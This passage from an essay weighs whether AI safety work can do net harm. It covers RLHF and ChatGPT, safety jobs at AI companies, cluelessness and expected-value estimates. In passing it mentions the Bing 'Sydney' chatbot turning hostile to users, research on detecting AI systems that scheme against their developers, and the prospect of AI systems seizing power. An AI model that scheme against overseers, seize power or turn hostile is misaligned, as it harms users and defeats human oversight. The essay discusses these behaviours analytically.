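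An Axios spokesperson told Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Axios stood by the report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

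The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Mills's article opened with the view that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power", while its headline referred to "human free will", a much stronger claim. Amodei denied the stronger claim and spoke only for himself, so his denial doesn't show that Mills was wrong about some of Amodei's employees.

Expecting a handover is also different from wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI had described a "silent consensus" in the industry a month earlier, but The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they agree that it's good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) talked to someone building AI at a large company who fits this description. He said that rule by a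 benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Readers could easily misread that figure if some of those people are merely resigned to a handover.

Mills reported that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of turning decisions over to AI was feeding a public backlash. If the engineer kept such opinions to herself for that reason, the result would probably be worse for everyone except, for a while, the company. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether people who build these systems expect to put them in charge, and secrecy may not last. A slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision, several years earlier, as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". If a reporter asks the engineer for her view, she can help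 by saying whether she means turning over tasks or government, and whether she is describing what she expects or what she wants.

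## When good safety work speeds up AI

The engineer could get her results right, describe them fairly and still do harm if her work helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. If her technique for steering models works, companies will put it in their products, sell more of them and spend the money on more powerful models. Better checking won't prevent this, because the harm comes from the work's success and grows with her skill.

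Faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions, imagines a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and 10 years with it. If a catastrophe would follow five years after AGI arrived, researchers could do half the work in those five years, but they would need ten years before AGI to do the other half. If AGI came in nine years instead of ten, they would run out of time.

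Faster progress might also have advantages. Another contributor suggests that if AGI came sooner, fewer groups would be building it at the critical time, which might make it easier for them to cooperate. Holding back now could also let money and computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in progress later. Most of the eleven contributors still seem to think that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal.

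### Routes from safety work to faster AI

Safety research speeds up AI most directly by improving products. People don't want to pay for an assistant that ignores instructions or insults customers, so research that fixes those faults is also product development. One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection notes that such research doesn't much improve a model's understanding of the world, which people generally see as a key source of the danger. But it brings in money for models that do understand more. It can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky, even when the research is sound and gives no false assurance.

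A safety researcher also gives a company her talent and reputation. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market their products. This is safety-washing if it makes a company look safer than it is, whatever the researcher intended. Hiring her could also speed up capabilities research, even if she does none herself, because the company might otherwise have moved one of its capabilities researchers into the safety post.

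Attention is the least predictable route, because people who hear a warning about powerful AI also learn that it may be possible. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk in 2014, and Musk then set out to build powerful AI himself. Goertzel is a veteran AGI researcher who rejects the most pessimistic predictions, so he isn't a neutral historian. Evaluators run a similar risk when they demonstrate a startling new ability, since rival developers learn that it is within reach.

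### The case of human feedback

The main historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

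Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and later defended that work (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*). He had seen it as a step towards the harder problem of how people can judge AI work that is too complicated for them to check. The proposed solutions, such as having AI systems help the judges or debate each other, all involve learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that even basic RLHF was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

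An early attempt to apply the method to language models in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. A larger team completed its first language-model project in 2019, and a follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticized RLHF in the comments under Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He compared the race ChatGPT had set off between Google and Microsoft to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. He also recalled arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, while its defenders said it wouldn't.

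Christiano replied that OpenAI could have got a similar result by training the model to imitate good conversations. He thought the free, convenient chat page and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3 mattered more. People hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and he expected they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he estimated at $200 to $500 billion a year. His $10 billion was therefore 2 to 5% of the total, which Christiano said he could probably agree with. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go unusually directly into building AGI.

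These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks of the speed-up. Christiano was one of many people who developed RLHF. His "wild" guess was that his own work, including early language-model training, sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. At 0.3%, four years of progress would have come about four days early.

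### Could OpenAI have done without it?

The commenters looked for evidence of what RLHF had added, partly by comparing two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first to imitate the answers that people rated highest, and the second with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But OpenAI may have changed other things too. Average performance is also weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it, and companies worry about that behavior because it can damage their reputations.

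Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile to users in early 2023, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. Its behavior may show what happens without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, so poor training data could have been the cause.

RLHF has since become a standard technique, as both men would have predicted. Companies would have adopted it whether it was crucial to selling chatbots or an obvious next step. Later adoption can't show which is true, because OpenAI had already published the method. Even in early 2023, the only other capabilities-focused company Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

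A critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would soon have developed it, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points, but his argument that others would have done the work reduces his credit for RLHF's benefits as well as his blame for the harm.

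He also conceded that the benefits came late. The more ambitious methods he hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. On these figures, his work on RLHF probably did less harm than its fiercest critics think and less good than he hoped, and I don't know whether its net effect was good or bad.

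Christiano argues that speeding up AI by a week did little harm in 2018 because so few people were working on AI risk. By the same reasoning, a week's acceleration does more harm now, because more safety work would have been done in that week. The field's staff almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, according to the 2025 count.

### Founding AI companies for the sake of safety

Christiano thinks there is a better case for criticizing safety-minded people for helping to train language models at all. Habryka, in a passage that Remmelt quotes, says that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is quite uncertain, but he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed. He thinks their effect on the speed of AI was large.

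Musk's part in founding OpenAI fits this account, if Goertzel is right about how the warnings affected him. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more emphasis on safety. Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan relied on the good character of its leaders, and that if they didn't deserve that trust, the company was just one more competitor in an arms race.

The usual reply is that the same people would have built AI anyway, somewhere less careful. Amodei's history gives this some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and came to understand the risks later. He then asked whether he should work in AI at all, and decided that the size of the risk depended heavily on who built AI and how. Some of the crucial technology also came from outside safety work.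 Christiano points out that language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The reply is weaker when applied to the companies than to their founders. A talented researcher at Google adds to one company's efforts, while a new company also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. To do more good than harm, the new company has to be careful enough, or influence its rivals enough, to make up for that pressure. Amodei has an interest in believing that Anthropic meets this standard.

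### The share argument

Few people will ever found an AI company, and Christiano has a more general reason for thinking that ordinary safety researchers needn't worry much about acceleration. His argument has four premises:

1. Even someone who tried full-time to advance AI would be a small part of that effort.
2. A safety researcher isn't trying to advance AI, so her part is smaller still.
3. She is a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner.
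4. That work really does make AI safer.

Suppose someone who enters AI safety does a share *s* of all useful safety work and speeds up AI by a fraction *f*. If dangerous AI is *T* years away, she brings it forward by about *fT* years. The rest of the field loses that time, and with it a fraction *f* of the work it would have done. Her net impact is therefore positive if *s* is larger than *f*, regardless of *T*.

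One 80,000 Hours contributor estimates *f* from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that number by 1/6,000, or 0.017%. The safety field had about 400 people in 2022, so an average member's share was 1/400, or 0.25%. That is 15 times as large, even if that person speeds up AI as much as someone who is trying to. If only a tenth of their work speeds up AI, the ratio is 150.

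Both counts are crude. Many conference authors do nothing to advance frontier AI, which makes *f* too low, but much of the progress comes from chips and money, which makes *f* too high. The third premise is also less secure than it looks from the numbers, because governments would have less time to write laws and companies would have less time to improve security, and her share of all that preparation is smaller than her share of safety research.

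The second premise is most likely to fail when the same work improves both safety and profit, as RLHF did. On the fourth premise, Christiano accepts that his argument fails if alignment work barely helps, but adds that the work would then be pointless, which is a more important reason not to do it.

### People with unusual insight

Someone replied to Christiano that the first premise may be wrong for the people he has in mind. If safety researchers are right about AI and most machine-learning researchers are wrong, they probably understand things that could speed up AI, and a few of them might contribute as much as a much larger group. RLHF is a good example, because Christiano says most researchers had dismissed it as impractical. An 80,000 Hours contributor says that AI talent is extremely concentrated, with top researchers responsible for large amounts of the total progress.

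Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. If he sped AI up by 0.3%, that would be 18 times the conference-based figure and slightly more than an average safety researcher's 0.25% share. He would therefore have failed the test if his safety work had been merely average. But he was a leading researcher in a field that was even smaller then, so his share was presumably many times higher, and he passes comfortably if his work was useful.

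The people most at risk of failing are therefore those with exceptional insight into capabilities and ordinary judgement about safety. A single idea could be enough. One contributor considers a brilliant idea that would bring AGI forward by six months, and advises against revealing it even to one's employer. If AGI were ten years away, those six months would be 5% of the remaining time, and hardly anyone does that large a share of the world's safety work.

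The objection is no stronger if capabilities progress is easier than safety progress. Christiano argues that if capabilities progress is easy, everyone else makes it quickly too, so one person's share of it stays about the same.

### Safety jobs at AI companies

The disagreement affects a real decision when someone is offered a job at a company that builds frontier models. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether those worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 answered. They answered anonymously, so they could speak freely, but readers can't tell whether any of them work for these companies.

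The harshest contributor compares AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of a profit, and advises readers to find an employer that keeps its research secret and doesn't push the frontier, or not to work at all. Another doesn't think that helping the most safety-minded company get to AGI first is a good enough reason to speed it up. By contrast, a third thinks that a single engineer usually has little effect on capabilities, and that strengthening the company's safety research can easily outweigh it. This contributor recommends spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a strong performer.

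Several contributors think the particular job matters more than the employer. A company famous for safety may have large teams that only accelerate capabilities, while a company with a bad reputation may have a team that does valuable safety work. One contributor says fundraising and publicity jobs are probably harmful, because they speed up the whole company and teach little that is useful elsewhere. Two warn that employees tend to absorb their colleagues' views and may stop worrying about AI risk without ever hearing a good reason to. One of these two suggests keeping friends who still worry.

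Remmelt thinks even the safety jobs at AI companies are net harmful, because safety researchers can't keep up with the engineers scaling up the models, their methods help sell the products, and managers under competitive pressure can reassign them. Derek Shiller asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. He thought capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried, and that only insiders could blow the whistle. Remmelt said whistleblowing was the crux, and asked when these employees would start to resist if they weren't already.

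80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt and said that even a non-safety role at an AI company could be the best step for some readers. But it removed two of the job board listings Remmelt had complained about.

Employees have since shown that they can act together. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. This is some evidence against the view that working at an AI company silences people. But signing a statement is much easier than refusing to build a model, and it doesn't show how much influence the signatories have over their employers.

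You also can't tell from a job title whether the work will speed up AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was leaving a major funder of safety work to help design Claude's character. If he does this well, Claude could become safer and more pleasant to use, and Anthropic could sell more of it.

### What a six-week delay is worth

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

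The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the effect much lower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland expected a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. He expected full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later if the company continued the practice as that research became automated. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days.

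If a six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by about two or three days, and the effect is proportional, an engineer who gets one of Anthropic's training runs started a day early brings those capabilities forward by about an hour and a half. That supports Christiano's first premise, at least for someone whose work affects one company's schedule. Whether the hour and a half is harmless depends on how much risk an hour adds.

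The estimate is less reassuring about people who produce new ideas, because it covers a delay at one company, Anthropic, and a published method can help every company at once. Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work is about as large as the modelled effect of Anthropic's whole delay, although a guess about 2017 to 2020 is hard to compare with a model of 2026. The delay has so little effect partly because research continues while the training run waits. An engineer whose methods speed up that research could therefore have a much larger effect than one who only helps a training run start on time.

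## How likely is it that a serious effort does net harm?

Knowing that she could do harm in all these ways doesn't tell the engineer how likely any of them is. Some people with long experience in the field think she is far more likely to achieve nothing than to do harm, others think people usually do harm unless they take great care, and a few doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability.

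### Do large harms happen by accident?

Christiano listed ways his work might turn out to have made the world worse, but added that once people are seriously trying to do good, it is usually a much bigger concern that their work won't matter. In his view, changing the world a lot takes a lot of effort, and people rarely do it by accident. The engineer would spend 40 hours a week trying to make AI safer and none trying to make it more dangerous, so if she has a large effect, it is probably the one she was working towards. Christiano thinks people are often making "a huge quantitative error" when they expect accidental harms to cancel out the benefits.

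Rethink Priorities, a research group, has a model with similar assumptions. According to a comment on Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), its default settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. Together, these imply a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. Users can change these settings, and nobody has measured the true values.

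Christiano also guesses that about half of all well-intentioned actions turn out to make the world worse. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains how both claims can be true. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects are much larger than the help you gave, and they don't cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. So when all the effects are counted, helping her is about as likely to have made the world worse as better.

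But you have no reason to think that helping her is more likely to produce a future dictator than walking past. The unforeseeable effects don't change the difference in expected value between the two choices, so you should help her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. The engineer will set off chains of events like this whether or not she takes the job.

Christiano makes an exception for people who seek political power or influence, and for people who undermine others' plans or set out to hurt them. Somebody usually loses if these efforts succeed, so harm is less of an accident. The Black Hand, the Serbian secret society that helped the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, may have made the world much worse, but it was trying to hurt people. The exception mostly doesn't apply to an engineer who trains and tests models, but it probably applies to a campaigner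 who wants to shut a company down, even if the campaign is a good idea.

The weak point in Christiano's argument is that a person can contribute to a large harm through other people's effort. If a company releases a dangerous model because of the engineer's test, thousands of other people did the work of building it. Crowding out people who would have done better also takes no special effort, and Christiano found this the most plausible explanation for his own hypothetical failure. And people who build AI are often trying to do good, as someone pointed out in reply to him, yet their work could end very badly. He still seems right about most safety jobs, since few of them influence a release or keep an exceptional person out of the field.

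### Barely better than even

Karnofsky is less optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), Rob Wiblin asked him whether people with well-defined safety projects could now be about 60% confident of doing good, with a 40% chance that the work would be neutral or harmful. Wiblin also asked whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were better than even but worse than 51 to 49.

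Wiblin's question grouped neutral results with harmful ones, so the 49% that people have since repeated as Karnofsky's chance of making things worse also includes the chance that he has no effect. Karnofsky didn't say how likely he thought that was, but Wiblin thought almost all of this work would turn out not to matter, and Christiano thinks much the same.

He gave three main reasons for his low estimate. Many people who work on AI want to improve the future over billions of years, and he thinks anyone who feels confident of doing that is mistaken. Reducing one danger can also increase another, because a method that stops AI systems from seizing power might help the wrong people seize it. Finally, whenever he returns to a project, he thinks of new reasons it might be good or bad, so he expects people to keep overestimating how reliably good their work is.

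Research that seems clearly good, such as work on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers, might still do harm by drawing people away from another approach that would have worked, or by making them think the problem is solved. Karnofsky even considers the possibility that the AI systems would have had better values than the people who controlled them.

Karnofsky's estimate depends heavily on how far ahead he looks. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was about right for interpretability, alignment and security work, judged by its effects over the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky largely agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows, and said that even giving out malaria nets would be very close to 50/50 if you counted the effects on all future generations. The engineer therefore has less reason to worry about Karnofsky's figure if she mainly wants people alive today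 to get through the next few decades safely. But the number of opposing camps still matters, and AI has more of them than global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die.

Karnofsky thinks the work is worth doing because the stakes are so high that even a small advantage can be valuable. But he doesn't think AI is orders of magnitude better than every other cause, and he wouldn't give up an incredible opportunity to help farm animals for mediocre AI work that he disliked. He works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a financial interest in believing that AI work is worthwhile, but no obvious interest in giving it such poor odds.

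His argument doesn't explain why the odds should stay above 50%. If he keeps finding new considerations, some could push his estimate below 50%. An advantage of less than one percentage point is also much smaller than the likely error in any such estimate. He seems to rely on a general belief that trying to help makes success more likely.

That belief has some merit. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a 2021 forum discussion of risks of suffering on an enormous scale, one participant imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game. One team studies the rules, while the other throws them away and watches television. The first team gets no feedback before the game and may come up with some terrible strategies, but you would still bet on it to win. The analogy works well for a technical problem such as detecting deception, but less well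 for Karnofsky's deeper worry, because people who disagree about who should control AI don't agree on what winning is.

### Harm as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks that doing good is the hard part. Hazem, a first-year university student, estimated that a new safety researcher would do as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to highly effective global health charities. Hazem assumed that safety research could reduce the risk from AI or do nothing, but never increase it. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, later pointed out that Hazem had credited the group with a probability it never gave and cited a forecast that doesn't exist. Hazem now endorses the estimate only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply.

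In a comment on April 10, 2026, Yudkowsky replied that all the difficulty lies in making the impact positive. He thinks it is very hard to have no effect, because even nonsense takes up people's attention, and easy to do harm, because a researcher who exaggerates her results encourages people who are desperate for any sign of progress. His argument assumes that the attention bad work uses would otherwise go to something more valuable, and that exaggerated claims make people less careful.

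The distraction argument is weaker if bad work is as common as Yudkowsky suggests. A reader who wastes two hours on the engineer's worthless paper would probably have spent some of that time on someone else's worthless paper, so the engineer's paper displaces less good work than it would if most papers were good. It could still do serious harm if it distracted people from something outside research, such as a campaign to stop dangerous development, but a paper with few readers can't distract many people. Its net impact may be negative, but only slightly, and Christiano could reasonably say that it didn't matter.

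His argument about exaggeration is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good the rest of the field is. If people are deciding whether to release a model, an exaggerated result makes them more likely to release it. But this happens only if they hear the claim and believe it, and an engineer can largely avoid the problem by describing her results accurately.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, raised a harm that honesty wouldn't prevent. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. He is less sure that work on today's models also displaces research that would help with superintelligence. Neither Yudkowsky nor Dickens counted harmful and helpful projects, so their comments explain how harm could be common without establishing that it is.

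### When no single probability seems right

Even Yudkowsky thinks people can tell whether their work is likely to help. Greaves describes decisions for which that may be impossible, and calls the problem complex cluelessness. It arises when:

- there are reasons to think that one option's hard-to-predict consequences would tend to be much better;
- there are different reasons to think that the other option's would be;
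- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving out malaria nets. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations. That could matter more than the lives saved directly, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't cancel out as they do when you help someone across the road, where it's equally plausible that helping leads to a future dictator's birth or prevents it. So you can't simply split the probability evenly between them.

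The 2021 forum discussion applies this to AI safety. An AI that doesn't care about people might wipe them out and fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. An AI with nearly human values would be interested in minds, so it might create enormous numbers of them, and a small mistake in its values could make them suffer. Safety research could therefore make extinction less likely and extreme suffering more likely.

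One participant compared this to darts. The bullseye is a good future, some other parts of the board have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. They thought AI developers would hit the board without help from safety researchers, so better aim would be an improvement. The person who had raised the problem wasn't convinced that getting closer to the bullseye would reduce suffering, even if a hit was certain.

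Suppose the possible good and harm are equally large, and the engineer thinks any estimate from 45% to 60% is reasonable for her chance of doing good. She should decline the job if the chance is 45% and accept it if the chance is 60%. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should keep the whole range instead of choosing one number. There may then be no definite answer to whether the engineer should take the job, which could explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

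Having a range of 45% to 60% is different from thinking the odds are exactly even. If the odds were exactly even, a promise to donate an extra $1,000 a year to a good charity would make accepting the job the better choice. But the donation is far too small to do that at every point in her range.

This kind of uncertainty has influenced some people's careers and grants. In 2025, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering, reportedly for similar reasons. The forum discussion quotes a funder who found nearly every AI-related project he examined about as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supported efforts to build knowledge and train people. I doubt this avoids the problem, because the people he trains will go on to do the kind of projects he was unsure about.

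Greaves herself raises the best objection. Choosing a degree, taking an ordinary job or having children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people just use their judgement. More philosophy wouldn't help someone who couldn't make any such decision. Perhaps people who want to do good should also accept some arbitrariness, or perhaps her three conditions don't fully explain their discomfort. She also takes seriously the orthodox reply that a rational person has to settle on some probability and act on it.

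*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the problem is worse because Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which may leave us clueless even about the old lady. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests that an option need not look better under every reasonable probability, and that looking better under most of them could count for something. But DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, worries that under severe uncertainty these comparisons become so vague that the same problem returns.

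Complex cluelessness doesn't favour staying out of AI safety. If the engineer can't tell whether taking the job would be better than declining it, she can't tell whether declining would be better either. Cluelessness is more troubling for someone who would give up a lot to enter the field, because they would be making a certain sacrifice for an uncertain benefit.

### Two heavy tails

*Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that effective altruists rely on the idea that a few extraordinary projects may do most of the good in a field, but overlook the corresponding possibility of extreme harm. If the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than typical ones, the worst may do orders of magnitude more harm.

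The philosopher William MacAskill suggested estimating the value of a whole class of projects from its best member. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that this ignores the worst one. If 999 projects each do one unit of good and one does 2,000 units of harm, the class has a total value of −1,001, even though all but one of the projects helped.

One of their arguments for a heavy tail of harm is that people can crowd each other out. Suppose the engineer is trying to solve a problem worth *G*. Let *p* be the chance that she solves it when nobody else would have, and *r* the chance that she prevents someone else from solving it. Her expected impact is

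(*p* − *r*)*G*.

Kokotajlo and Oprea are right that a heavy tail of benefits makes very large losses possible, because the loss if she gets in the way is as large as the gain if she succeeds. But the average is negative only if *r*, the chance that she gets in the way, is larger than *p*, the chance that she succeeds. If employers choose the better candidate more often than not, *r* should usually be smaller than *p*. The person who loses the post may also solve the problem somewhere else. The risk of net harm is higher for someone who claims a topic without competing for it.

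One argument for heavy tails is that a project's effectiveness is the product of many independent factors, which should make its distribution at least as heavy-tailed as a log-normal. This supports large differences in the size of projects' impact, but multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. The model therefore allows for net harm only if at least one factor, such as whether the project is aimed at the right problem, can be negative.

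Suppose 5% of projects do harm, whatever the size of their impact. Some of the harms will be enormous, but the projects together will still do 90% as much good as they would if every one helped. For them to do net harm, the harmful projects would need an average impact more than 19 times as large as that of the helpful ones.

AI safety work could do net harm even if most projects helped, if the most influential projects were the harmful ones. If the sizes of projects' effects follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1, which roughly fits publication counts, the largest 16% of projects account for half of the total effect. If all of those were harmful and the rest were helpful, the good and harm would cancel out. With σ = 2, the largest 2.3% would be enough. Nobody knows which spread fits AI safety, and it would be surprising if every large project were harmful. The founding of a leading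 AI company plausibly had a very large effect, but people still disagree about whether it was good or bad.

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that preventing a terrible project can be one of the best things a person does. This follows if terrible projects exist, but the advice is risky because undermining other people's plans is one of Christiano's exceptions. It is safer to start by abandoning a bad project of your own.

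### Risks that skill can't remove

The engineer can reduce some of the risk herself by checking her results, not exaggerating them, asking who else would take the post, and turning down a project that mainly helps to sell a product. Other risks depend on whether the field's strategy is right, and she would share those with her colleagues however skilled she was.

*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes one way that safety research could do net harm. Companies may accept more risk than is good for society because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a very powerful system if it thinks the risk of disaster is below 10%, but society would be better off if it waited until the risk was below 1%. Without safety research, the risk is 15%, so the company waits. Good research by hundreds of people lowers the risk to 8%, so the company releases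 the system and exposes society to a danger it would not have faced if the company had kept waiting.

If the company would have accepted a 20% risk, it would have released the system anyway, and the same research would have nearly halved the chance of disaster. Whether everyone's work does net good or harm therefore depends on how much risk the company will accept. Karnofsky believes that many AI developers don't want to slow down and may not believe in the risks. If he is right, companies that would release anyway are more common, and safety research looks better. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run suggests that at least one developer responds to safety concerns, though a six-week delay is very different from refusing to release a system.

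Shared risks also change what a larger field can achieve. In the interview, Wiblin objected that doubling the number of people working on every kind of AI safety would surely have a better than 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because the random errors of many people partly cancel out. If 1,100 people work on equally large, independent projects, and each person has a 51% chance of doing good instead of harm, the chance that they do more good than harm in total is about 74%. With twice as many people, it is about 82%.

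Now suppose everyone in the field relies on the same assumption, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a 56% chance of doing good if it is true and a 46% chance if it is false. Each person's overall chance is still 51%, but the chance that the field helps is now only about 50%, because the field will almost certainly do good if the assumption is true and harm if it is false. Doubling the field would barely change this. Karnofsky's answer therefore depends on people's errors being fairly independent, and many errors won't be independent in a small field whose members read the same arguments.

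People inside the field aren't sure that it has helped so far. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* puts the chance at "maybe 60%", a loosely held estimate. In *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant expects that some people's work is net negative but notes that everyone disagrees about whose. A participant in the 2021 discussion admitted that people who have made AI safety their career are probably biased towards thinking that it helps.

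The field's record so far matters less to the engineer's decision than it may seem. If AI safety did harm by encouraging people to found OpenAI or by making chatbots easier to sell, she can't undo that by turning down a job. The field may also have good projects left whether or not its past work did good. She should worry about the record mainly if her team is about to repeat its mistakes.

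## Putting numbers on benefit and harm

The engineer's decision depends on more than her chance of doing good. She also has to guess how large the good or harm would be, and to compare the job with what she would do instead. If *B* is the average benefit when her work helps and *H* is the average harm when it backfires, her expected net impact is

E(N) = P(good) × B − P(bad) × H − A,

where *A* is the value of her best alternative.

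The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because her work may have no effect. Let *q* be the chance that her work does good, given that it has an effect. If benefit and harm are equally large, her expected effect before subtracting *A* is (2*q* − 1) times the gross figure, which is what she could expect if every effect were good. The last column of the table applies this to Hazem's estimate of $5.1 million a year in equivalent donations.

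| Chance that an effect is good (*q*) | Share of the gross figure left | $5.1 million a year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −10% | −$0.5 million |
| 51% | 2% | $0.1 million |
| 60% | 20% | $1.0 million |
| 70% | 40% | $2.0 million |
| 80% | 60% | $3.1 million |
| 90% | 80% | $4.1 million |

At 51%, one more percentage point doubles the expected value, while at 90% it adds only 2.5%. It's also easy to put the wrong number into the formula. Someone who says a project has a 60% chance of helping may also think it has a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing harm. The expected value is then half of *B*, rather than the fifth of *B* in the table's 60% row.

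### Estimates that leave out harm

In 2022 Jordan Taylor made a table to find out how far opinions about AI would have to shift before a safety career stopped looking valuable. Taylor divided the chance that alignment researchers as a group would avert a disaster, such as 10%, by the number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average researcher's contribution, and one more person will probably add less. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5 to 10%. Taylor added a correction for diminishing returns.

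Taylor had also written that safety research was unlikely to do enough unexpected harm to outweigh its benefits. Another commenter listed ways it might, including false reassurance and the spread of dangerous information. Taylor then softened the claim, but still thought the harms would have to be "pretty darn negative" to outweigh a real risk of extinction.

This doesn't follow, because the same stakes apply to the harm. If good research can lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, bad research might raise it by the same amount. High stakes increase both *B* and *H*. They are a good reason to prefer safety work to an alternative with lower stakes if *q* is comfortably above 50%, but they don't increase *q*.

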